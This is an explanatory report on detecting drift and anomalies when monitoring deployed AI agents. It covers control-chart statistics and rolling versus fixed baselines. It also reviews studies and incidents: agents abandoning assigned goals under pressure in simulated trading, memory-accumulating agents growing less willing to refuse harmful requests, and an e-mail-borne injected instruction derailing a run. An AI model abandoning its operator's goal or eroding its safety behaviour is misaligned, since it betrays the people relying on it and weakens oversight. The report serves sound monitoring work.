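# Drift detection and anomaly detection for monitoring AI agents over time

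## What do drift and anomaly mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as search engines, databases and e-mail accounts. Organisations that use agents monitor them after release by measuring what the agents do and comparing new measurements with old ones. Anomaly detection is the search for measurements that would be improbable if the agent were behaving as before. Drift detection is the search for lasting changes in behaviour, including changes too slow to show in any one measurement.

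Both ideas are older than AI agents. In 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart, which is still the standard tool for spotting unusual readings. Schlimmer and Granger coined the machine learning term "concept drift" in 1986, according to Žliobaitė's *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010).

### What an operator can measure

A run is one execution of one task, from the instruction to the last step. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a sequence of steps in which the agent reads from outside systems, for example by looking up an order, or writes to them, for example by sending an e-mail, transferring money or changing a record.

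The logs of these runs record how many steps the agent took, which tools it called and in what order, how many tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) it used, and how often it refused a task or escalated one to a person. Task success and answer quality are harder to measure because they require a judgment from a person or a second language model, or a comparison with a reference solution. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of trustworthy correct answers to check against as a barrier to monitoring. Such answers are often late, expensive or never available.

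*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the longest list of agent measurements and combines 12 of them into one index. They cover the consistency of answers; the choice, order and settings of tool calls; coordination between agents that work together; output length; new types of error; and the share of interactions that a person had to correct. Rath tested the index only on simulated workflows, so it is useful here as a list of things to measure.

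A metric is any quantity that an operator computes from an agent's activity, and a reading is the metric's value for one period or one run. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a general way to turn logs into statistics. A scoring rule converts each completed interaction, consisting of a prompt, a response and any feedback that followed, into one number. A monitor then tests the stream of numbers to determine whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good.

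### Baseline, noise and control limits

An agent's baseline is the past behaviour with which new readings are compared. For an agent that handles 200 tasks a day and escalates 10% of them, the baseline is a mean of 20 escalations a day. A fixed baseline comes from one reference period and stays the same; Rath, for example, uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow. A rolling baseline is re-estimated from the most recent readings. Re-baselining means deliberately replacing a fixed baseline with a new one.

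The agent will not escalate exactly 20 tasks every day, even if nothing about it changes. Different tasks arrive each day, and language models add randomness of their own: as Rao and colleagues note, an agent that performs the exact same task twice may produce different results. Variation of this sort is noise. Its usual measure is the standard deviation, σ, the typical distance of a reading from the mean. For a proportion p measured on n independent tasks,

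σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/200) ≈ 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points. In tasks, that is about four a day. The formula assumes that each task has the same chance of escalation and that tasks do not influence one another. An outage that trips up fifty tasks at once breaks the second assumption, and real daily counts will then scatter more widely than the formula implies.

A control limit is the value beyond which a reading raises an alarm. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes the conventional chart, which has a centre line at the baseline mean and a limit on either side, commonly at three σ. For the example agent, the limits are 3.6% and 16.4%, so a day with 8 to 32 escalations raises no alarm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a reading falls outside three-σ limits by chance with probability 0.0027, split equally between the two sides. That is one false alarm in about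 370 readings, or roughly one a year for a daily metric. The average run length is the mean number of readings before an alarm, here about 370. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it causes.

The three-σ limit is a convention, and NIST calls the underlying false-alarm risk of two in a thousand "purely arbitrary", leaving the choice to whoever bears the burden of a needless investigation. The noise model matters as much as the limit. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) gives the example of a quantity whose true value is 100, measured with noise of σ = 1. If the noise is normal, a measurement of 105 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million times. If it follows a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has heavier tails, such a measurement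 occurs more than once in 2,500. Escalation counts, token counts and run lengths are seldom exactly normal, and token counts in particular tend to have long upper tails, so the nominal false-alarm rate is only a first estimate.

### Anomalies

An anomaly is a reading or run that is improbable given the baseline. The surveys mostly distinguish three types. A point anomaly stands out by itself. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of an unusually large credit transaction, and for an agent it might be a run with 400 tool calls where ten are usual. A contextual anomaly is a value that would be ordinary in another context. A temperature of 35 °C, for example, is normal in a German summer but anomalous in winter. Similarly, if an agent's escalations always peak on Mondays, the Monday figure is worth investigating when it occurs on a Thursday.

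A collective anomaly is a group of readings that are unusual only when taken together. Olteanu and colleagues mention a sensor that sticks for a while and keeps reporting the same valid value. Suppose the example agent's log showed exactly 20 escalations on ten successive days. Each reading would equal the baseline mean, but the lack of variation would suggest a fault, probably in the logging. NIST similarly warns that if the first 25 of 30 points on a control chart fall above the centre line and the last five fall below it, the pattern needs explaining, even if all 30 are inside the limits.

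Researchers do not always define these types the same way. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) finds that some apply "contextual" to short segments of neighbouring points and others to points that recur with the season. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that contextual and collective anomalies are sometimes put in one category, since both depend on what surrounds a reading. The distinctions matter mainly for choosing a method, because some techniques that find point anomalies miss the other two types altogether.

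### Drift

Žliobaitė defines drift as a change in the source of the data, meaning the probability distribution that generates them. Individual readings can scatter widely without any drift, as long as that distribution stays the same. Under this definition, a seasonal cycle known in advance is not drift, but a cycle with uncertain timing is. For a metric, drift is a lasting movement of its distribution away from the original baseline.

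Drift can take several forms. In abrupt (or sudden) drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment. For example, an operator rewrites the agent's instructions overnight, and the escalation rate is 15% from the next morning on. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns after an interval. This can happen when a tool fails at unpredictable times and the agent works around it until someone repairs it.

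Slow drift can be gradual or incremental. Žliobaitė calls drift "gradual" when the old and new sources are both active and the new one supplies a growing share of the data. "Incremental" drift passes through many sources, each so similar to the one before that the change is noticeable only over a longer period. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds that the intermediate states may not be statistically significant, and that no clear boundary separates old from new. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) records a dispute among researchers over whether the two types really differ.

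The difference disappears in a daily escalation rate. A provider might move a growing share of tasks from a model that escalates 10% of them to one that escalates 12%, or a single model's escalation rate might rise slowly from 10% to 12%. If tasks are assigned at random, the daily counts follow the same distribution in both cases, so no test on those counts alone can separate them. An operator would need to know which model handled each run. "Gradual" can therefore cover both cases when the metric is a rate.

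Whether drift counts as abrupt or gradual depends on the observer. *Characterizing Concept Drift* defines drift as gradual if the change over a given span of time stays below a given maximum, and the analyst chooses both. Žliobaitė argues that categories of drift cannot be mutually exclusive, because speed and severity are relative to the stretch of data being examined. For example, a six-week decline looks gradual on a two-month chart but abrupt on a ten-year one.

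### Where the categories overlap

*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) distinguishes drift from momentary changes, which it calls outliers or "blips". This distinction works well at the extremes, but a sudden shift in the level of a series falls in between and fits both terms. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) classifies such a shift as a collective anomaly because no individual point in it is anomalous, while a drift researcher would call it a textbook case of abrupt drift.

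Olteanu and colleagues distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from normal behaviour, from a drift, which establishes a new normal. The data on both sides of a change point (the moment when one distribution replaces another) are normal, and they look anomalous only when judged by a model of the other side. A collective anomaly that persists is therefore a drift.

Suppose the example agent escalates about 14% of its tasks for five days in a row. Those days were a collective anomaly if the rate then returns to 10%, but the beginning of a drift if it stays at 14%. Nobody can tell which on the fifth day, so any working definition has to specify how long a change must last before it counts as drift. Rath's index flags drift only after the score has stayed below its threshold for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The choice of three has no deeper justification than the three in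 three σ.

### Three time scales

An agent's behaviour can change within one run, across runs, or across versions of the model and its tools. Each scale has its own unit of observation and standard of comparison.

Within a run, each step is judged against the task. An agent that sets out to refund an order and ends up rewriting the customer's address has strayed from its task within minutes. Across runs, each run or day of runs is compared with a baseline of earlier runs. Behaviour can change slowly across runs only if something carries over from one run to the next or something around the agent changes. Memory can carry over, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can exaggerate a user's mild preference a little more each time. The kinds and difficulty of the tasks the agent receives can also change.

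Comparing across versions means comparing the system before and after someone changed it. Xie lists the parts where such change can enter: the prompts, the model, the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. Model and tool updates often happen at a definite moment, so they tend to produce step changes, although a staged release can spread a step over weeks.

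An agent's behaviour can change within runs while staying stable across them, or the reverse. If 3% of runs go off task around the thirtieth step every week, there is a problem within runs but no drift across them. An escalation rate, by contrast, can climb for a month while every run stays on task, because the agent is allowed to hand cases to a person.

### Rival uses of the word

Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, describe the common terminology of AI monitoring as "nascent". Olteanu and colleagues find no perfect consensus on the term "drift" even in the older statistical literature. Many authors use "shift" for abrupt changes and "drift" for smooth ones, while data-mining researchers use "concept drift" for both. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes a table that matches the competing names for the same few patterns.

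Work on agents uses the word more broadly still. El Hamraoui and colleagues define drift inside a single run. Because a task can usually be done in more than one acceptable way, they start with the set of all executions that would fulfil it faithfully. Drift occurs at the first step from which the run can no longer sustain a match with any execution in that set. This definition requires neither gradual change nor a history of earlier runs, so a malicious instruction hidden in an e-mail can cause drift in one step. In statistical terms, such a run is more like an anomaly, and drift would be a lasting rise in the share of such runs.

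*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) applies the term "drift" to single prompts. The tool, written for coding agents, compares each user message with two sets of short "anchor" texts, one describing good working habits and the other describing mistakes that users have flagged. Its drift score is the message's average similarity to the three closest good anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones, and a score below −0.032 triggers a warning. On held-out prompts labelled by a language model, the score separated good from bad with an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable performance for a classifier, but the tool scores only the user's message, before the agent answers, and compares it with fixed texts, never with earlier scores. A single score therefore can't show change over time, although a weekly average of the scores could.

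Other definitions count only harmful change as drift. Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024), in *What is model drift?*, an explainer from IBM, define model drift as the degradation of a model's performance, and Rath defines agent drift as progressive degradation of behaviour. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* measures drift as the distance between an agent's current memory and a trusted record of the truth, so any drift is an error. These are reasonable concerns, but an operator often cannot tell at the time of an alarm whether performance has fallen. A rising escalation rate may mean that the agent has grown less competent or more careful, or that its tasks have become harder. With the statistical definition, a lasting movement away from the original baseline, an operator can identify drift first and investigate later whether performance has fallen.

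### Two cases

The agent with 200 tasks a day and a 10% escalation rate can go wrong in two ways that call for different detectors.

In case A, the agent escalates 35 tasks on a single day, or 17.5% of that day's tasks. Its true escalation rate is 10% before and after that day. The 17.5% reading is a point anomaly. It lies 3.5 σ above the baseline mean, beyond the upper control limit of 16.4%.

Case B is gradual drift across runs. The true escalation rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day for 40 days, from 10% to 12%, and stays there. Each day's increase is a tenth of a task. By the end, the agent hands over an average of 24 tasks a day instead of 20, and the new mean is less than one σ above the old one. Case A gives the people who take over escalated tasks 15 extra cases, once. In case B, the expected total of extra cases passes 15 on day 17, and from day 40 it grows by four a day.

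## Do AI agents really drift?

Case B is invented, so evidence is needed on whether real agents change in that way. The best-controlled evidence comes from studies in which researchers deliberately provoked drift within single long runs. The main evidence on change across runs and versions comes from developers' published reports on their own products, and most of the faults they describe began on a specific day. The most precise figures for slow decline come from a simulation.

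### Within a run: the trading experiments

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model received a goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions from the operator), such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each quarter, it read an update and bought or sold shares. The updates contained messages that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but none told the agent outright to change its goal. Stakeholders complained about returns, news articles described competitors' success, and once the agent had strayed, further articles praised its new strategy.

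The researchers sorted the shares into those that served the assigned goal and those that served the competing one. They also ran each model without any pressure, and compared how much of the available budget went into goal-serving shares. The drift score is

GD = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the goal-serving share of the budget in the undisturbed run and φ_e is the share in the run under pressure. Negative differences count as zero. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

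Each experiment ran for 30 quarters with 20 random variations, and every model drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best and was almost unaffected after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Its drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, and its only lapses were failures to sell some of the old shares. All four models drifted more through such inaction than through wrong purchases,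 so a monitor that counted only an agent's actions would have understated the drift.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether length alone caused the drift by replacing the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies and tool calls with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. They explain this as pattern-matching, in which a model is more likely to continue a behaviour the more examples of it appear in its context. If so, each step that drifts from the goal could make further drift within a run more likely by adding another example. But most of the correlations between the random-string test and the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result "only suggestive evidence".

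These scores are also weak evidence of whether the change was gradual, because they add up investments from the start of the evaluation. If an agent abandoned its goal completely at quarter 15, its score would still rise smoothly.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a score that starts afresh each quarter:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S_t − M_t)/B_t,

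where S_t is the amount invested in line with the goal in quarter t, M_t is the amount invested against it, and B_t is the total budget. An agent that returns to its goal returns to a score of zero. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers kept for comparison, drifted again.

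The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues took a 30-quarter transcript in which GPT-4o mini had strayed from its goal, and had each model continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to stray. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude, which reason at length before acting, generally identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued it. When the transcript included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

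A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately.

These results have limits. The first handover test relied on a single transcript. In a second environment, where the agent had to rank emergency-room patients by insurance status despite messages urging it to consider medical need, most models recovered fully after a handover. Some of the measured drift also came from an ambiguous prompt, since GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares already held. All the models now have successors. Arike and colleagues add that real agents are unlikely to face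 such binary goals or persistent pressure. Still, an agent can pass a test that starts with an empty context and fail when it inherits a long one, so operators should test both conditions.

### In use: faults that accumulate

The best-documented case from deployment is the decline in the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error on 5 August began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing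 error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix for it on 4 September and had rolled back the changes that caused the other two faults by 12 September.

The affected share grew twentyfold in 26 days, in steps that each had an identifiable date and cause. The harm was also uneven across users and platforms. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. On Amazon's platform, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%.

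Suppose the example agent had been running on Sonnet 4, with one request per task, and that misrouting raised a task's chance of escalation from 10% to 50%. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, the escalation rate would have been 10.3%, which would have been indistinguishable from noise on a daily chart. When it affected 16% of requests, the escalation rate would have been 16.4%, right at the upper control limit.

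Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow detection. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and when they spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they can catch routing faults that a test on a separate copy of the model would miss.

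Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes:

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Older reasoning deleted from sessions after an idle hour, with a bug that repeated the deletion every turn | 26 March | 10 April |
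| Prompt instruction limiting the length of the agent's messages | 16 April | 20 April |

Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The second change also made the agent gradually worse within runs. After a session had been idle for an hour, the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

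Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations.

One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, analysed her own records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times the agent read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2. It also reports that an automatic check for behaviour such as stopping too early or asking for needless permission found nothing before 8 March, then about ten violations a day until the end of the month.

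An operator would chart metrics like these, but they do not identify the cause. Laurenzo linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. That decision is not among the three causes Anthropic listed, though the first, the lower reasoning effort, dates from four days before the violations began.

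The nearest match to case B is OpenAI's October 2025 investigation into complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had been getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault and attributes the problem to a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time. One shift was that a growing percentage of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation, clears it and continues from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance falls with each compaction in a session.

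That is enough to cause a slow decline without any new fault. If, for example, 90% of ordinary sessions succeed but only 80% of compacted ones do, a rise in the compacted share from 10% to 30% lowers the overall success rate from 89% to 87%. The team did not publish the actual shares, so the size of the effect is unknown. It had started investigating because of public complaints, while its main product metrics showed no obvious problem.

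### Across versions: OpenAI's goblins

A habit can also build up over several generations of a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI measured the rise but did not find it especially alarming. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, the company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors involving creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

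The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which training rewarded answers that mentioned the creatures, some of those answers became training material, and later models mentioned the creatures even more. GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

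The goblin habit is harmless, and most of these figures are about a chatbot, although the habit also appeared in Codex. It matters here because it kept growing from version to version without causing any evaluation to fail. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would have made the total change look smaller than it was.

### Agents that keep memories

An agent that keeps memories between runs can change even if nobody updates it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests an agent that stores records of runs that earned good feedback, then retrieves those that resemble its current task and uses them as a guide.

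*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) offers the most useful measurements of such agents because it follows them over time. Agents in a simulated household learned from their own stored experience, all of it from harmless tasks. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed. The rate rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In experiments that ran beyond 800 steps, safety declined further.

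An operator who starts the baseline period after the early rise would treat the less safe behaviour as normal. Harmful requests may also be rare in an agent's ordinary work, so its daily metrics could stay level while its safety declined. The operator would then have to send harmful test requests to notice the change.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares agents before and after they accumulate memory. With accumulated memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused harmful instructions 45% less often, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a second experiment, unsafe behaviour appeared only when the agent had memory. Particular incidents in that agent's experience could trigger it, so memory does not always change behaviour gradually.

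Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set them tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. Across 105 scenarios, the models chose worse settings for their tool calls at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The study compares the two conditions at a single point in time, so it shows that memory can shift a tool-use metric but not how quickly that happens as memories build up.

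Undoing a change to an agent may be harder than making it. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. Its behaviour stayed almost as far from the starting point as it had been before the restoration. The memories may have carried the change forward, but this was one run, and the researchers also consider whether their measure produced the effect. Clearing the memory as well would not settle which explanation is right, because the underlying model retains nothing between calls. It would receive exactly the same input as at the start, so the measured drift would be zero or close to it by construction.

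### The Agent Drift simulation

The most detailed account of slow decline is Rath's *Agent Drift*, and its numbers need careful handling because they describe simulated systems. Rath modelled 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate on business automation, financial analysis or compliance checks. With the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline, his index combines its 12 measurements in four groups, each measurement scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

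ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B.

Each letter is the average of three measurements. C covers consistency, including how stable the reasoning steps are and how well confidence is calibrated. T covers tool calls. I covers coordination, measured by how often the agents agree, how efficiently they hand over work and how well each keeps to its role. B covers the rest, including how often humans intervene. The alarm triggers when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

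This rule would not suit the example agent. Human intervention is one of three measurements in a group with a weight of 0.20, so it contributes at most 0.067 to the index. If escalations became so frequent that this measurement fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed at 1, the index would fall only to 0.93 and the alarm would not go off. Even if all three measurements in the group fell to 0, the index would still be 0.80. The rule can detect only changes that affect many measurements at once or severely affect a heavily weighted group.

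The rule can also be slow. If the windows do not overlap, it needs 150 interactions to raise an alarm, more than the 127 in the median simulated workflow. It needs only 52 if each window starts one interaction after the previous one starts.

Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure uses a looser threshold of 0.85, so it is not the median time to an alarm. He also reports that, in the simulation, stable workflows (those scoring above 0.85) had a task success rate of 87.3%, compared with 50.6% for drifting ones (those scoring below 0.70). Drifting workflows had 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones, but this comparison is partly circular because the intervention rate is a component of the index.

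A simulation of this sort can show how an index would behave if agents declined in a certain way, but it cannot establish that agents do decline that way. Even so, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* cites Rath for the claim that biases accumulating in memory shift an agent away from its instructions.

### The missing records

To settle whether agents drift slowly across runs, researchers would need a daily record of one agent's metrics over many months, the dates of every change to its model, prompt and tools, and some description of the tasks it received. No such record appears to be public. Developers hold the data, but their incident reports include a few figures from periods when something went wrong and little about ordinary months, so outsiders cannot estimate how often or how fast agents drift.

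Some public data are partly useful for studying drift. SyFI Lab's *TraceLab* (2026) contains traces of a university research group's everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, released to help engineers design the systems that serve such agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and includes success rates. That period covers nearly all of the seven weeks in which the three changes to Claude Code were causing problems, but the study's main findings concern how people and Claude divide the work and how much a user's expertise matters. Comparing weekly success rates with the dates of the three changes would show whether the decline that users noticed also appeared in those rates.

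## Why can every reading look normal while the trend leaves the baseline?

Users of Claude and Codex noticed a decline while the developers' routine measurements still looked normal. This can happen because the shift is smaller than the noise in a single reading, or because the baseline moves along with the drift. People often confuse these causes, but the first calls for collecting more data and the second for keeping the baseline fixed. Drift can also go unnoticed when unlike tasks are averaged together, or when it consists of small changes to many metrics at once.

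The calculations for the example agent below follow from the definition of case B and elementary probability, not from a published study.

### A shift smaller than the noise

In case B, the escalation rate rises from 10% to 12% over 40 days. With a fixed baseline, the upper three-σ limit stays at 16.4%. The full rise of 2 percentage points is 2/2.12 = 0.94σ, so once the rate reaches 12%, a daily reading must still be 2.06σ above that mean to cross the limit. If the noise is normally distributed, that happens on about 2% of days.

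The chance is smaller during the climb. On day t, the shift is 0.05t/2.12 ≈ 0.0236t standard deviations. If the noise on different days is independent, the probability of no reading above the limit in the first 40 days is

Φ(3 − 0.0236 × 1) × Φ(3 − 0.0236 × 2) × … × Φ(3 − 0.0236 × 40) ≈ 0.74,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. About three times in four, then, the agent completes its whole drift without an alarm.

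These figures assume normal noise, but escalation counts have a longer upper tail and scatter more as the rate rises. The exact binomial calculation, in which an alarm needs 33 or more escalations out of 200, gives higher chances of an alarm:

| Upper limit of 16.4% | Normal noise, constant σ | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a day when the true rate is 10% | 0.13% | 0.29% |
| Alarm on a day when the true rate is 12% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
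| No alarm in the first 40 days of case B | 74% | 55% |

The exact chart detects case B more often, but it also raises twice as many false alarms on the upper side. Under either calculation, 40 days without an alarm is more likely than not.

Even when a reading does trigger an alarm, the operator may not recognize the drift. The next day's reading has at least a 96% chance of falling back inside the limits, so the pattern looks like case A, with one bad day among ordinary ones. An operator who reads the 33 escalations from the day of the alarm may find nothing unusual and close the alert.

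A drift that never stops must eventually cross a fixed limit. If the escalation rate kept rising by 0.05 points a day, its mean would pass the 16.4% limit on day 128, when a reading would have about a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. The first alarm would probably come much earlier, with a 50% chance of one by about day 53 if the noise is normally distributed. Case B is harder to catch because the rate stops rising at 12%. From day 40, an alarm takes 50 days on average under the same noise assumption, long enough for another 200 extra escalations.

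Quesenberry measured the same weakness by simulation in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* (1993). He shifted the mean of a normally distributed process by one σ, close to the final shift in case B, and counted how often each test raised an alarm within the next 30 readings. With the baseline known exactly, the three-σ test raised an alarm in only about half of the runs. He also tested two charts that combine each reading with earlier ones. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total of deviations from the baseline, and an EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart plots an average in which older readings count less and less. Both raised an alarm in about 98% of runs, although he had set them to roughly the same false-alarm rate as the three-σ test.

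The tests differ in how much of the data they use. The three-σ test checks only whether each reading, taken alone, is beyond the limit. *Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018) makes that step explicit by scoring each reading as 1 if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 16.4%, a month of readings around 12% would produce almost the same string of zeros as a month around 10%. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compares the two approaches on short production runs. For shifts of 1% to 5%, the EWMA chart shortened the average time to an alarm by roughly 15% to 40% when the measurements were moderately to highly variable. For shifts of 10% or more, the two charts were essentially equal because both signalled within one or two inspections.

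Whether a shift is smaller than the noise also depends on the period each reading covers. A weekly reading of the example agent covers 1,400 tasks, so σ falls to 0.80 percentage points and the same two-point shift becomes 2.5σ. A 30-day reading covers 6,000 tasks and the shift becomes 5.2σ, so drift that hardly shows on a daily chart would be obvious on a monthly one. But a monthly chart can't raise an alarm until the month is over, and it averages a single bad day like case A with the rest of the month. A CUSUM on daily readings catches case B without that wait.

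### A baseline that follows the drift

A monitor with a rolling baseline can miss drift even when the metric has no noise. Suppose a metric rises by a constant amount b every day. The monitor subtracts the mean of the previous w readings from each new reading, divides the difference by the standard deviation of those w readings, and raises an alarm when the resulting score exceeds three.

The previous readings lie 1, 2, …, w steps below the newest one, where a step is one day's rise. Their mean is therefore (w + 1)/2 steps below it. The sample variance of w equally spaced values is w(w + 1)/12 in squared steps, so their standard deviation is √(w(w + 1)/12) steps. The score is

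z = [b(w + 1)/2] / [b√(w(w + 1)/12)] = √(3(w + 1)/w).

The slope b cancels out of the score, so a 30-day window gives 1.76 whether the escalation rate rises by a hundredth of a point a day or by a full point. A seven-day window gives 1.85, and the score approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the window gets longer. Even a window of two readings gives only 2.12, so no slope can trigger a three-σ rule once the whole window lies on the line.

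A steeper line puts the newest reading further above the window's average, but it also spreads out the readings within the window, so their standard deviation grows in exactly the same proportion. The newest reading therefore stays the same number of standard deviations above the average, however steep the line is.

Noise makes the score smaller, because it adds to the standard deviation without adding to the average gap. The typical score becomes approximately

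z ≈ [b(w + 1)/2] / √(σ² + b²w(w + 1)/12).

For case B with a 30-day window, the gap is 0.775 points and the denominator is 2.17 points, so the score is about 0.36. With a seven-day window, the score is only 0.09. A fixed baseline gives 0.94 on day 40, which is still weak evidence but considerably stronger than either rolling score. Individual scores scatter around these values, so the rolling chart can still raise an alarm by chance. Near the end of the climb, the rolling chart with a 30-day window raises an alarm on fewer than 1% of days, compared with about 2% for the fixed chart.

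The two charts differ even more once the drift ends. By day 70, all 30 readings in the rolling window come from days when the true rate was 12%, so the rolling chart's average score returns to zero and its only remaining alarms are false ones. The fixed chart still has a 2% chance of an alarm each day, so noise only delays its alarm. The drift is still visible in the rolling window's average, which is now about 12%, five standard errors above the original 10%. The rolling chart doesn't show this because it never compares its current baseline with its first one.

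Quesenberry found a related effect in charts that estimate the mean and standard deviation from all the readings so far. He points out that readings taken after a shift inflate the estimated standard deviation, which makes the shift harder to detect, and that as they enter both estimates, the chart eventually settles back into the pattern of a stable process. His EWMA chart detected a one-σ shift in 14% of runs when only five readings preceded it and in 91% when 100 did, close to the 98% it achieved with a known baseline. A change soon after an agent's launch is therefore especially easy to miss. Much of the loss with five readings comes from the poor initial baseline, so these figures do not isolate the effect of updating the estimates after the shift.

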